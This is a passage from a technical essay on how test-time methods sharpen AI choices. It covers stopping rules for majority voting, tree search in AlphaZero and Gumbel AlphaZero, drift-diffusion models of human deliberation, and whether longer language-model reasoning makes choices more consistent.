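Evidence that pools different questions can make likelihood look more useful than it is. Huang, Block and colleagues found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they tested, but this can happen simply because easy questions get both likelier and better responses. Bahuguna separated the two effects for a narrower measure, the model's confidence in the letter of its final multiple-choice answer. Correct samples were somewhat more confident across the whole benchmark, but not when compared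 with other samples for the same question. Even when a sample's answer differed from the majority's, the model typically gave it odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next option. Qwen's reasoning has apparently determined the answer before it writes the letter, so weighting votes by this confidence would add little. The accuracy gains from selecting whole responses are therefore better evidence for sharpening than the pooled log-probabilities.

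### When to stop sampling

Taking a fixed number of votes wastes samples on easy questions. The safest way to use fewer samples is to stop once the remaining votes can't change the winner, as *EMS* (2026) does. If the plan is to take 11 votes and the first six agree, the other five are unnecessary.

Other rules stop earlier and accept some risk. Adaptive-Consistency, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes, uses only the vote counts of the top two answers, v₁ and v₂. It starts with a uniform prior over the leader's share of those votes, so the posterior is a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. It stops when the probability that the share exceeds one half passes a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, four unanimous votes are enough. This can be overconfident when two options are nearly tied, because a uniform prior treats near-ties as unlikely. If β₀Δ = 0.1, the first four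 votes are unanimous about 13% of the time, and in 40% of those cases they favour the worse option.

Komiyama and colleagues decide when to stop sampling by using a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the votes fit the hypothesis that the current leader is the true mode than the hypothesis that it isn't. Their rule also allows for answers that have not yet appeared. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100.

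A rule used by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, has an especially simple link to choice temperature. Voting continues until one answer leads every other by m votes. With two options, the better one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ).

Since (1 − p)/p = exp(−β₀Δ), this is exactly the softmax rule with β = mβ₀ at every gap. Near a tie, reaching a lead of m takes about m² votes on average, so β again grows with the square root of the number of votes. For β₀Δ = 0.1, requiring a lead of 30 gives 95% reliability after about 540 votes on average, half as many as a fixed-size vote needs.

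Some newer rules guarantee a limit on the risk of misidentifying the mode, the answer the model gives most often, even though the system checks after every vote. *CITE* (2026) certifies that a chosen answer is the unique mode and keeps its error guarantee whenever sampling stops. *BARS* (2026) can also refuse to answer when the top two answers are too close, though its language-model experiments use a faster version without the formal guarantee. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that one guaranteed rule, PPR-1v1, can be too cautious to use with a practical number of samples. All these guarantees concern only whether the mode is correctly identified, and the mode can still be a wrong answer.

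### Voting on actions and plans

Majority voting is easy to apply to actions when the agent chooses from a fixed set. If the model's probabilities are available, sampling may be unnecessary. *System1-Arena* (2026) presents the available actions as options in a question and executes the most probable one, the action that would win a vote with unlimited samples.

Meyerson and colleagues applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. Their system asked for each move separately, discarded responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, and executed a move only after it won the vote. It completed the puzzle without an error. A small lead can be enough. If each proposed move is right 99% of the time and competes with a single wrong alternative, the formula gives about a 34%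 chance of finishing without a mistake when the winning move needs a lead of three votes, and about 99% when it needs a lead of four.

When a model votes on each move, the environment doesn't have to be reset between votes, because the model only proposes moves from the current position and the system carries out the winning one. But voting on the results of complete attempts requires a simulator or separate copies of the environment, since a real attempt changes the conditions for the next one.

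Votes for long plans are harder to count because two plans are almost never identical. Suppose 60% of the sampled plans delay a software release, split evenly between three ways of doing so, and 40% release it immediately in the same way. Exact matching chooses the immediate release, but grouping the plans by their main decision chooses delay. The system's behaviour therefore depends on how the developer groups the plans, even though the vote doesn't measure how good they are.

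Developers can leave the grouping to a model. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) implements universal self-consistency by having the model read all the numbered responses and return the number of the one most consistent with the rest. The same paper also groups responses with similar meanings. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes Soft-SC, which replaces vote counts with likelihood-based scores for agents whose actions rarely match. The survey warns that extra votes can produce a confident error when it is unclear which answers match or when samples share the same mistake.

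Voting on one action at a time avoids much of the matching problem but can miss the best plan, because the most popular first step may not belong to the most popular plan. A mistake may also be impossible to undo. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that an agent's options for recovery shrink as a task goes on. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. In software engineering, 40.4% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps after a correct one. Part of that difference is probably because some tasks are harder, but if a mistake makes wrong actions the most common, voting on the next step will make them even more likely.

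## How does tree search concentrate choice on higher-valued actions?

Best-of-n selection and majority voting compare finished candidates, while tree search looks ahead at what could follow each action and spends most of its computation on the actions that look best so far. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaZero used to play chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's neural network serves as both the base policy, by giving a probability for each legal move, and the scorer, by estimating how good the position is.

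### One simulation

AlphaZero builds its tree through repeated simulations, often 800 per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and has four steps. The first is to select a path through the existing tree, taking at each position the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π₀(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took action a, π₀(a) is the action's probability under the base policy, and n(a) is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to all actions at that position, and c is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as the search visits a more often.

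When the path reaches a new position, the second step expands the tree by adding it. In the third step, the network evaluates the position, or the search uses the actual score if the game is over. The last step backs up the result by updating Q and n for every action on the path, with the result's sign reversed for the opponent's moves.

Looking ahead can change which action seems better. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a one-player example. Going left ends the game with a score of 1, while going right leads to a second choice between −3 and 2. An agent that made the second choice at random would average −0.5 by going right, so left would look better. The paper's search method, a faster variant of AlphaZero's, runs about 500 simulations on the right branch and gives the option that scores 2 a 99.6% probability at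 the second choice. The estimated value of going right rises to 1.98, and the search goes right 98.4% of the time. Looking ahead matters most for actions whose benefits come later, as the benefits of instrumental advantages usually do.

### Visit counts and temperature

After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses according to how often it visited each action. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed that these visit counts follow a rule very similar to softmax.

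Every visit to an action shrinks its bonus, so always visiting the action with the highest total pushes the totals towards equality. Let y(a) be the share of visits that go to a, counting one extra visit per action. The bonus is then λπ₀(a)/y(a), where

λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

and |A| is the number of actions. If all the totals equal some number α, then

y(a) = λπ₀(a) / (α − Q(a)),

with α set so that the shares sum to one.

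Grill and colleagues prove that this distribution maximises the average value minus λ times a KL divergence from the base policy. The weight λ acts as a temperature, and it falls once the number of simulations, N, exceeds the number of actions. The fall is eventually in proportion to 1/√N, so the search relies more on the values it has found and less on the base policy.

Exponential tilting solves almost the same problem, but its KL divergence averages over the new distribution, while tree search's averages over the base policy. Tree search's penalty becomes infinite if the share of any action the base policy might take falls to zero. Inferior actions therefore always keep some share, and the search's choices sharpen more slowly than a softmax's.

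With two actions that are equally likely under the base policy, the solution simplifies to

log-odds of the better action = arsinh(Δ/λ),

where arsinh(x) = ln(x + √(1 + x²)). A softmax with temperature λ would have log-odds of Δ/λ. The table compares them for c = 1 and a gap of 0.05. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, this gap is worth 2.5 percentage points of winning probability.

| Simulations | λ | Better action, share of visits | Better action, softmax with the same λ |
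|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.136 | 59% | 59% |
| 800 | 0.035 | 76% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 91% | 99% |

For small gaps, arsinh(Δ/λ) is nearly equal to Δ/λ, so the effective inverse temperature is 1/λ, or about √N/c. With c = 1, it is about 28 after 800 simulations and 100 after 10,000. It grows with the square root of the number of simulations, so doubling it takes four times as many. Majority voting follows the same square-root law.

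When the gap Δ is large, the worse action's share of visits is about λ/(2Δ), which falls only as 1/√N, while under a softmax it would fall exponentially. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1. One pays +1 60% of the time and the other 40%, a gap of 0.4 in average value. With c = 1, the worse machine would still get about 4% of the visits after 800 simulations and 2% after 3,200. An experimenter who estimated β from large gaps would therefore underestimate how strongly the search favors the better action when the gap is small. With 10,000 simulations, the choice rate at a gap of 0.05 implies a β of 46, less than half the value near a tie.

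These figures describe the ideal distribution, which the actual visit counts only approximate. Grill and colleagues prove that if the ideal distribution stays fixed during the search, no action's share of visits differs from its ideal share by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N), where |A| is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. With 800 simulations, that limit is about 0.1 percentage points for two actions but 31 points for the 362 possible moves in full-sized Go. They recommend calculating the ideal distribution from the values the program has found and choosing from it directly. This helps most with few simulations, because a newly discovered good move may need many more visits before its share reflects its value.

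The reversed penalty also affects actions that the base policy rarely proposes. Take the earlier action with a base probability of one in a thousand and an advantage of 0.01. Exponential tilting gives it a probability of 0.27% at β = 100 and 96% at β = 1,000. Tree search with the same λ gives it about 3% and 90% of the visits, so it chooses the rare action more often under weak selection and less often under strong selection. But with c = 1, these two settings require 10,000 and a million simulations. If both actions start with the same estimated value, the search doesn't try the rare one until about the thousandth simulation.

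### Playing the most-visited action

Visit shares are the system's choice probabilities only if it samples from them. *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model* (Unverzagt, 2023) explains that AlphaZero and its successor MuZero apply a further temperature to the visit counts. At a temperature of 1, they sample actions in proportion to visits, which helps them explore during training, and at 0 they play the most-visited action.

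Playing the most-visited action removes the remaining randomness. In the two-action example, a 59% share after 50 simulations becomes a 100% chance of choosing the better action, unless errors in the value estimates have reversed the ranking.

The base policy can still decide the outcome if it favours the worse action. Let p be the better action's probability under the base policy. From the formula for y(a), the better action gets more than half the visits only when

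Δ > 2λ(1 − 2p).

If p is 40% and c = 1, a gap of 0.05 overturns the base policy's preference after about 60 simulations, while a gap of 0.005 needs about 6,400. At a temperature of 0, the choice is already deterministic. Extra simulations reduce the smallest gap that can overturn the base policy's preference, so their effect differs from that of lowering a softmax temperature.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

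AlphaZero's search can make a policy worse when there are too few simulations to try every action. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose base probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The third has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. The base policy earns 0.2 on average, but a search that tries only the two most probable actions earns 0.

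Gumbel AlphaZero randomly samples m different candidate actions from the base policy. It does this by adding independent Gumbel noise g(a) to each action's logit and keeping the m actions with the highest totals. In the example, two actions sampled this way include the valuable action 49% of the time, compared with 36% for the two independent draws of best-of-2.

The search then divides its simulations among the candidates by a procedure called Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of about 50 simulations each. In each round, every remaining candidate gets the same number of visits, and the worse half drops out. The ranking uses

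g(a) + logit(a) + (c_visit + max visits) × c_scale × Q(a),

where "max visits" is the visit count of the most-visited action. Danihelka and colleagues set c_visit to 50 and c_scale to 1, with a c_scale of 0.1 for Atari video games.

The noise g(a) is the same as in the first draw. If every action is a candidate and the value estimates are exact, the noisy-maximiser interpretation of softmax implies that the winner is a sample from the exponentially tilted base policy. That policy's inverse temperature, β, is the multiplier on Q(a). It starts near 50 and grows linearly with the number of visits, while AlphaZero's grows with the square root of that number.

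This makes Gumbel AlphaZero far more decisive than AlphaZero when the simulation budget is small. In the earlier example of two equally likely actions with a value gap of 0.05, β is 51 after two simulations, one for each action, and Gumbel AlphaZero chooses the better action 93% of the time. With 200 simulations, β is 150 and it chooses the better action 99.9% of the time. AlphaZero's visit share for the better action would be 54% with two simulations and 66% with 200.

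For Atari games, Danihelka and colleagues also divide the values by their range in the search tree. If the values span only 0.01, a difference of 0.01 then has as much influence as the largest possible difference would elsewhere. In Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything relevant, setting c_scale too high reduced the score because the search gave too little weight to what the base policy had learned.

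The noise g(a) is the last source of randomness in the choice, and a developer can set it to zero after training. In Unverzagt's tests on tic-tac-toe, this cut the number of bad decisions by a factor of about 2.1, although the best-trained agent averaged fewer than one bad decision across all the positions in the game. Danihelka and colleagues found that keeping the noise did no harm in 9x9 Go. This is expected when β is high, because the noise then rarely changes which move is chosen unless the moves are almost equally good.

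Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, point out that Gumbel AlphaZero uses the same β for an action it has visited once as for one it has visited a hundred times. They give each action its own inverse temperature,

β(a) = β_max × τ² / (τ² + σ²(a)),

where σ²(a) is the variance of the error in its estimated advantage over the base policy, and τ² is how widely true advantages vary. If the two are equal, the estimated advantage counts half as much as a perfectly known one. A poorly explored action thus stays closer to its base probability, whether its estimate is high or low.

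### Results across search budgets

Most published comparisons vary the number of simulations during training, which affects both how good the network becomes and how decisively the program chooses. Danihelka and colleagues trained 9x9 Go programs with 2 to 200 simulations per move, then tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while the Gumbel version of MuZero learned even with two. In chess, with 400 simulations during training, the Gumbel version matched AlphaZero.

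Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) ran a similar comparison in *MiniZero* but used 400 simulations in every test. In 9x9 Go, programs trained with 200 simulations were the strongest. In Othello, the Gumbel versions trained with two simulations were at least as good as those trained with 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that Othello needs less search because it usually has fewer legal moves.

They also tried starting with two simulations and increasing the number to 200 during training, without raising the total. By the end of training, this produced stronger programs in both games than a constant 16 simulations. Early in training, the values are inaccurate, and searching more with them can make decisions worse.

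More search didn't always help in Atari games. In Phoenix, a shooting game, the agent trained with 50 simulations learned to stay at the left edge of the screen, out of the boss's range. It survived longer than an agent trained with two simulations but scored less, because it never beat the boss. The agent with two simulations kept drifting into danger and discovered how to win. The agent with 50 had settled on a safe strategy before it learned that a riskier one was better.

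To isolate the effect of search during play, Oren and colleagues gave every program the same trained network and varied the number of simulations in chess and 9x9 Go. Their per-action temperature, combined with a network that also predicts the value of each action, beat every other variant at every number of simulations they tested. In a separate 9x9 Go experiment, they trained a network for each program. The same combination gained 277 Elo points over Gumbel AlphaZero, equivalent to winning about 83% of games, while the per-action temperature alone gained 108 points, or about 65% of games.

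Elo ratings can't be converted into choice temperatures. A game involves many moves, the gaps in value between the options differ from move to move, and a program can win more often because it estimates values better, because it more consistently picks the move it rates highest, or both.

### Searching over a language model's steps

A language model can use tree search by treating each reasoning step or tool action as a move. There are too many possible steps to list, so the system has to sample a few candidates. Danihelka and colleagues describe the same solution for robots with continuous movements. Sampled MuZero draws some actions from the base policy, then searches among them as if they were equally likely, because the sampling already accounts for their probabilities. As with best-of-n, search cannot select a step that the model never proposes.

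With so few branches and simulations, AlphaZero's visit counts would do little to sharpen the choice. Suppose the model proposes four steps, one of which leads to a correct answer 5 percentage points more often than the others. With 32 simulations and c = 1, λ is 0.16 and the best step gets 32% of the visits, only slightly more than the 25% it would get from an even split. Under Gumbel AlphaZero's rule, β would be 62 and the best step would be chosen 88% of the time. But a language model's value estimates usually come from a learned scorer or a few trial completions, and their errors can easily exceed 5 points.

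Tree search improves on best-of-n mainly because it can select at every step instead of only at the end. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right a quarter of the time. A complete answer is right about once in a million attempts, so the best of 16 is almost certainly wrong. If the system instead samples 16 candidates for each step and a perfect scorer keeps a correct one whenever there is one, it generates the same 160 steps but reaches the correct answer 90% of the time.

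Real step scorers are much weaker than this. Talwar and colleagues tested a simple form of tree search that scores partial answers by their probability. It beat low-temperature sampling on MATH500, but on GPQA Diamond it did worse than choosing among complete answers by average log-probability. A probable partial answer can still lead to a wrong conclusion, and the search can't recover the right beginning after discarding it.

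Ji and colleagues' power sampler looks further ahead by generating possible continuations of each candidate before choosing one, much as a tree search evaluates a move by what follows it. But it, too, scores the continuations only by their probability under the model.

In pure reasoning, the result of each step is always known, because it is just the old text plus the new step. An agent that acts on a website or a company's files has to test each action in a copy of the environment or predict the result. Predictions become less reliable as the search goes further ahead. Wu and colleagues saw this in Gravitar, an Atari game whose surroundings change unpredictably. MuZero's learned model diverged from the real game as the tree grew deeper, and training with 50 simulations gave lower scores than training with two.

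## What do models of evidence accumulation say about thinking time and accuracy?

Near a tie, majority voting and AlphaZero's visit counts become more decisive only with the square root of the effort spent on them. The drift-diffusion model, an older theory of how people decide, contains the same square root. Psychologists borrowed it from statistics in the 1960s to explain why people make mistakes and why some decisions take longer than others. In this model, the chooser collects noisy evidence about which option is better and stops when there is enough. Waiting for more evidence lowers the choice temperature but takes time.

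### The drift-diffusion model

Let x be the evidence for the better option minus the evidence for the worse one. It starts at zero. In each short interval dt, x rises by kΔ dt on average, where Δ is the value gap and k is how strongly the gap affects the evidence. Random noise with variance σ² dt is added to this rise. The agent takes the better option if x reaches +a first and the worse option if x reaches −a first.

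A person judging which way dots are moving on a screen gets evidence from the screen, while a person choosing between two snacks has to get it from memory and introspection. *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Strzalecki, 2023) lists these as the inner sources of information in a decision.

To find the accuracy, compare a path that reaches +a at time t with its mirror image, which reaches −a at the same time. Without drift the two would be equally likely. With drift, the total change over time t is normally distributed with mean kΔt and variance σ²t, and the density at +a is exp(2akΔ/σ²) times the density at −a. The time t cancels out. These are therefore the odds of a correct choice whenever the agent stops, and

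P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2akΔ/σ²)),

the formula that Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give in terms of the error rate. This is the two-option softmax rule with

β = 2ak/σ².

The threshold a thus sets the choice temperature. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) uses this equivalence to fit people's choices and response times together. Bian, Guo and Wang point out that the equivalence is exact only if the evidence starts midway between the thresholds. If it starts halfway between that midpoint and one threshold, the option at that threshold is chosen 75% of the time when the two options are equally good, and the choice curve only approximates a softmax.

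### What a lower temperature costs in time

The mean decision time, which Srivastava and Leonard also give, is

mean time = (a/(kΔ)) × tanh(akΔ/σ²).

When the gap is small, tanh(akΔ/σ²) is close to akΔ/σ², so the mean time approaches a²/σ². Doubling β by doubling the threshold a therefore quadruples the time spent on near-ties. When the gap is large, tanh(akΔ/σ²) is close to 1 and the mean time is about a/(kΔ), so doubling β in the same way only doubles the time.

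The table shows this for an agent that takes one second on average to decide an exact tie when β = 10.

| Value gap | β = 10 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 1.0 s | 50%, 4.0 s | 50%, 100 s |
| 0.01 | 52.5%, 1.0 s | 55%, 4.0 s | 73%, 92 s |
| 0.1 | 73%, 0.92 s | 88%, 3.0 s | over 99.9%, 20 s |
| 0.5 | 99.3%, 0.39 s | over 99.9%, 0.80 s | over 99.9%, 4.0 s |

The agent spends the most time on choices where it has the least to gain. At β = 100, it deliberates for 92 seconds over a gap of 0.01 and gains an average of 0.0023 over choosing at random. With a gap of 0.5, it deliberates for four seconds and gains 0.25. It deliberates longest over exact ties, where more thought can't improve the outcome.

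Better evidence can make an agent both faster and more decisive. If k doubles while the threshold stays the same, β doubles, near-ties take no longer than before, and easy choices take half as long. If the agent instead thinks for longer by raising its threshold, β grows only with the square root of the time it spends on near-ties.

### Fixed deadlines

Suppose instead that an experimenter stops the agent at time T, and it takes whichever option the evidence then favours. The evidence is normally distributed with a mean and variance that both grow in proportion to time, as Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, set out. In the notation used here, the mean is kΔT and the variance σ²T, so

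P(better option) = Φ(kΔ√T/σ),

which has the same form as the formula for majority voting. Matching its slope at a gap of zero to that of a softmax gives

β ≈ 1.6k√T/σ.

Again, doubling β takes four times as long, because the evidence for the better option grows in proportion to T but the noise in proportion to √T.

A threshold still uses time more efficiently than a deadline. Near a tie, a deadline has to be about 57% longer than the threshold rule's mean time to give the same β. The difference grows with the gap, because the threshold rule stops as soon as the evidence is clear. To be right 99% of the time at a given gap, an agent with a deadline needs 2.4 times the mean time of an agent with a threshold.

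### Wald's sequential test

The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. The test chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the left option is better by Δ" and "the right option is better by Δ". After each observation, it takes the ratio of that observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) explains that the test chooses a hypothesis when the total crosses one of two preset limits, and otherwise takes another observation. If the observations become very small and very frequent, the running total becomes a drift-diffusion process.

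No other test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues express the same property in terms of time in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*. Drift diffusion is the fastest procedure for a given accuracy and the most accurate for a given speed. They also prove that some trade-off between speed and accuracy always maximises the reward rate, meaning the share of correct answers per unit of time. A chooser facing a long series of decisions should therefore set a finite threshold even if thinking uses up nothing but time.

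Meyerson and colleagues' rule of voting until one answer leads by m votes is a simple case of Wald's test. Suppose each vote goes to the better of two answers 60% of the time. Stopping at a lead of 15 then gives an error rate of 0.23% and takes about 75 votes on average. A majority vote with a fixed number of votes would need just under 200 to be as reliable.

But the guarantee covers only the two hypotheses that the test compares. If the two answers are equally likely, reaching a lead of 15 takes 225 votes on average, which is more than the fixed-size vote uses. Wald's test assumes that one option is better by a known amount, so it keeps sampling for as long as the evidence stays balanced.

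### When the size of the gap is unknown

People rarely know in advance how much better one option is than another. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) work out what an agent should do in that case. Their agent believes that each option's value comes from a normal distribution, and it watches a noisy signal of each value. It loses utility at a constant rate c while it watches, so it has to decide when to stop as well as what to choose.

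If the agent knew the size of the gap, the best threshold would be constant, as in Wald's test. Suppose the agent has thought for a long time and the evidence is still close to zero. If it knows that the options differ by Δ, it must attribute this to noise, and it is in the same position as when it started. If it doesn't know the gap, it should conclude that the options are probably about equally good. It then gains little from finding out which is better, so it should stop and pick one. Each new piece of evidence also changes the agent's beliefs less than the one before, which is another reason to stop.

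Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the optimal threshold eventually falls toward zero in proportion to 1/t, where t is thinking time. The threshold may rise at first, but the estimated difference in value needed for the agent to stop decreases from the start.

A falling threshold means that the choice temperature rises during deliberation. The mirror-image argument works for any symmetric threshold, so a choice made at time t has odds set by the height of the threshold at that moment. For long deliberations, Fudenberg and colleagues' approximation to the optimal threshold implies a choice temperature of about

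2c(t + t₀),

where t₀ is the time it takes for the evidence to become as informative as the agent's prior beliefs. The product ct is what the agent has already paid for thinking, so the temperature is at least about twice that amount. An agent that has spent time worth 0.05 on a decision, and then makes it, takes an option that is better by 0.01 no more than about 52.5% of the time.

An agent that loses value for each second it spends thinking should therefore leave small gaps partly unresolved. Choosing the better option 95% of the time, instead of half the time, is worth 0.45Δ. The time needed is proportional to 1/Δ², so a gap half the size takes four times as long to detect. The extra thinking is worthwhile only if Δ³ is larger than some multiple of the value lost per second. For the agent in the table, with a loss of 0.001 per second, the smallest gap worth resolving this reliably is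 about 0.05. Resolving gaps of 0.005 would be worthwhile only if the loss per second were a thousand times smaller.

Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this scaling in a 2015 paper. If the spread of values shrinks to a tenth of its size and the penalty per unit of time to a thousandth, the optimal threshold on the estimated difference in value also shrinks to a tenth. The agent's choices are then as reliable as before, but each takes a hundred times as long.

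These conclusions assume a constant penalty per unit of time. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that any threshold, rising or falling, is optimal under some schedule of penalties. An agent whose penalty for further thinking falls over time might have good reason to raise its threshold.

### Why quick choices can be more accurate

Making people wait before they choose gives them more information, so they should choose better. Yet in many experiments where people choose their own timing, slower decisions are less often correct. Fudenberg and colleagues explain how both can be true.

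Part of the explanation is that when an agent faces the same problem many times, the early evidence is sometimes strong by chance, and the agent then stops quickly and is usually right. If the threshold is constant, this exactly offsets the benefit of the extra information in slower decisions, so quick and slow choices are equally accurate. If the threshold falls over time, slow choices are less accurate because the agent makes them on weaker evidence.

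The rest of the explanation is that problems vary in difficulty, which matters even when the threshold is constant. Suppose that an agent with β = 10 faces gaps of 0.5 (easy) and 0.01 (hard) equally often. It takes 0.39 seconds on average to decide the easy cases and gets 99.3% of them right, while the hard cases take a second on average and it gets 52.5% of them right. An observer who sees only the times and outcomes will find that quick choices are much more accurate. But lowering the threshold to speed up the agent's choices would make it less accurate on both kinds of problem.

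Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in their model these selection effects together always at least offset the benefit of extra information, as long as the agent's prior beliefs match the problems it faces. Average accuracy then never rises with the time the agent chose to take. This result applies to one agent facing one class of problems. The pattern can reverse across agents, because an agent that loses less by taking time will be both slower and more accurate.

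### Choosing snacks

Fudenberg and colleagues tested their model on data from an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010). Krajbich and colleagues asked 39 people not to eat for three hours, then had them rate 70 foods from −10 to +10. Each person then made about 100 choices between pairs of foods, knowing that they would have to eat the food they chose in one randomly selected trial. Fudenberg and colleagues treated the difference in ratings as the value gap, and counted a choice as correct if the person chose the food they had rated higher.

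They fitted each person's choices and response times with a threshold of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant if h = 0. For 36 of the 39 people, h differed significantly from zero, so the threshold fell with time. This form fitted better than an exponentially falling threshold for 30 of the 39.

A direct comparison of response times gives weaker support. Correct choices were significantly faster than incorrect ones for only 12 people. Seven people were slower on average when they were correct, though none of those differences was significant. People made few mistakes, so the test had little statistical power. The stronger result depends on the rest of the model being right, including the assumption that equal differences in ratings reflect equal differences in value.

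A later experiment by Bhui, which Fudenberg and colleagues describe, avoids that assumption. People judged whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right, and were paid in proportion to the number moving in the direction they chose. The experimenter therefore knew the exact value gap. Quicker decisions were again more accurate, and a falling threshold fitted the data better than a constant one.

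### Choosing chess moves

Chess is a much harder task, but a computer can still score each decision. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players with Elo ratings of at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster level. They left out each player's first 15 moves, which are often memorised, and used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, to find the best move in every position.

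The players made the best move 56.5% of the time and took 2.7 minutes per move on average. As the drift-diffusion model predicts, they spent longer on close decisions. When the best move was worth one pawn more than the second-best, players took about 38 seconds less than when the two were equal, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to find it.

Among moves by the same player in the same game, each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. Adjusting for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and the gap between the two best moves reduced this to 1.6 points.

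The players decided how long to think, and they probably thought longest about positions they found difficult in ways that Stockfish's measures don't capture, so this result doesn't show that thinking makes grandmasters play worse. Sunde and colleagues cite earlier studies in which players performed better when they had more time. There is a hint of the same effect in their own data: among moves that took equally long, players with ten more minutes left on the clock were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to find the best one.

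The data are less clear about whether long thought is especially unhelpful when the moves are close in value. It appears to be when Sunde and colleagues count only whether the player found the best move, but the relationship reverses sign when they measure how much worse the chosen move was. The second measure is more relevant to choice temperature, because picking the second-best move does almost no harm if it is nearly as good as the best.

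### Paying for information instead of time

Softmax choice can also follow from a penalty on information processing. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs*, consider an agent that incurs a penalty of T for each unit of KL divergence from its default distribution over actions. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty involves the same trade-off, so the solution is again exponential tilting, with β = 1/T. With two options and an even default, slightly raising the probability p of the better option raises expected value by Δ per unit of probability and raises the penalty by T × ln(p/(1 − p)). The agent stops when the two are equal, which is when the log-odds of the better option equal Δ/T, so T is the choice temperature.

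*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) reaches a similar result for an agent that doesn't know the values of its options. The agent may ask any question about them, but its payoff falls by T for each unit of information it uses in choosing. Its best policy is again a tilted distribution, in which how often it takes each option on average serves as the default. If the options look alike before the agent learns anything, this reduces to the ordinary softmax rule.

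In both accounts, choosing more decisively takes more information, but the amount needed doesn't depend on the gap between the options, as decision time does in the drift-diffusion model. Moving from a coin toss to a 95% chance of picking the better of two options takes 0.49 nats of information, whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. In the drift-diffusion model, reaching 95% takes 10,000 times as long for the smaller gap. At an exact tie, an agent that chooses how much information to use will use none, because a coin toss is good enough. An agent with a fixed threshold takes longer at a tie than at any other gap.

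How much utility an agent must give up to resolve ever smaller gaps in value between options therefore depends on which account is right. If the gaps become ten times smaller, an agent that gives up utility for each unit of information will be just as reliable if it gives up a tenth as much per unit, while an agent that accumulates noisy evidence must give up only a thousandth as much per unit of time to stay as reliable.

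The difference comes from what the agent can ask. Matějka and McKay's agent can ask directly which option is better, and it needs only the information in a one-word answer, however close the two values are. An agent that has only noisy impressions of each value can't ask this directly, so it needs many more impressions when the values are close. The information account fits best when the values are exact and available, such as two prices in a catalogue. Evidence accumulation fits best when each look at an option gives a slightly different impression of its worth.

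## Does longer reasoning make language models choose more consistently?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The steps in that chain aren't independent, unlike those in evidence accumulation, where each step is a fresh, noisy look at the options. If reasoning did work like evidence accumulation, four times as many steps would double the effective inverse temperature near a tie, and the model would reason longest about the closest choices.

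Each reasoning step depends on everything the model has already written, so errors in different steps tend to be related. Suppose the noise in any two steps has a correlation of 0.1. Then 100 steps are equivalent to only about nine independent ones, and no number of steps can be equivalent to more than ten. With 100 of these correlated steps, β would be about three times as large as with one step, compared with ten times as large if the steps were independent.

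An early mistake can also persist. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of introducing none. Longer reasoning would then make the answer less reliable, unless the model catches enough of its mistakes.

Longer reasoning can also change which considerations affect the choice. It may include a risk that a quick answer would have left out, which changes the values in the softmax rule and not just the temperature. Unlike a reduction in noise, this can change which option the model is most likely to choose.

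### Inconsistency as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They sampled at least 30 responses to each question and split the model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

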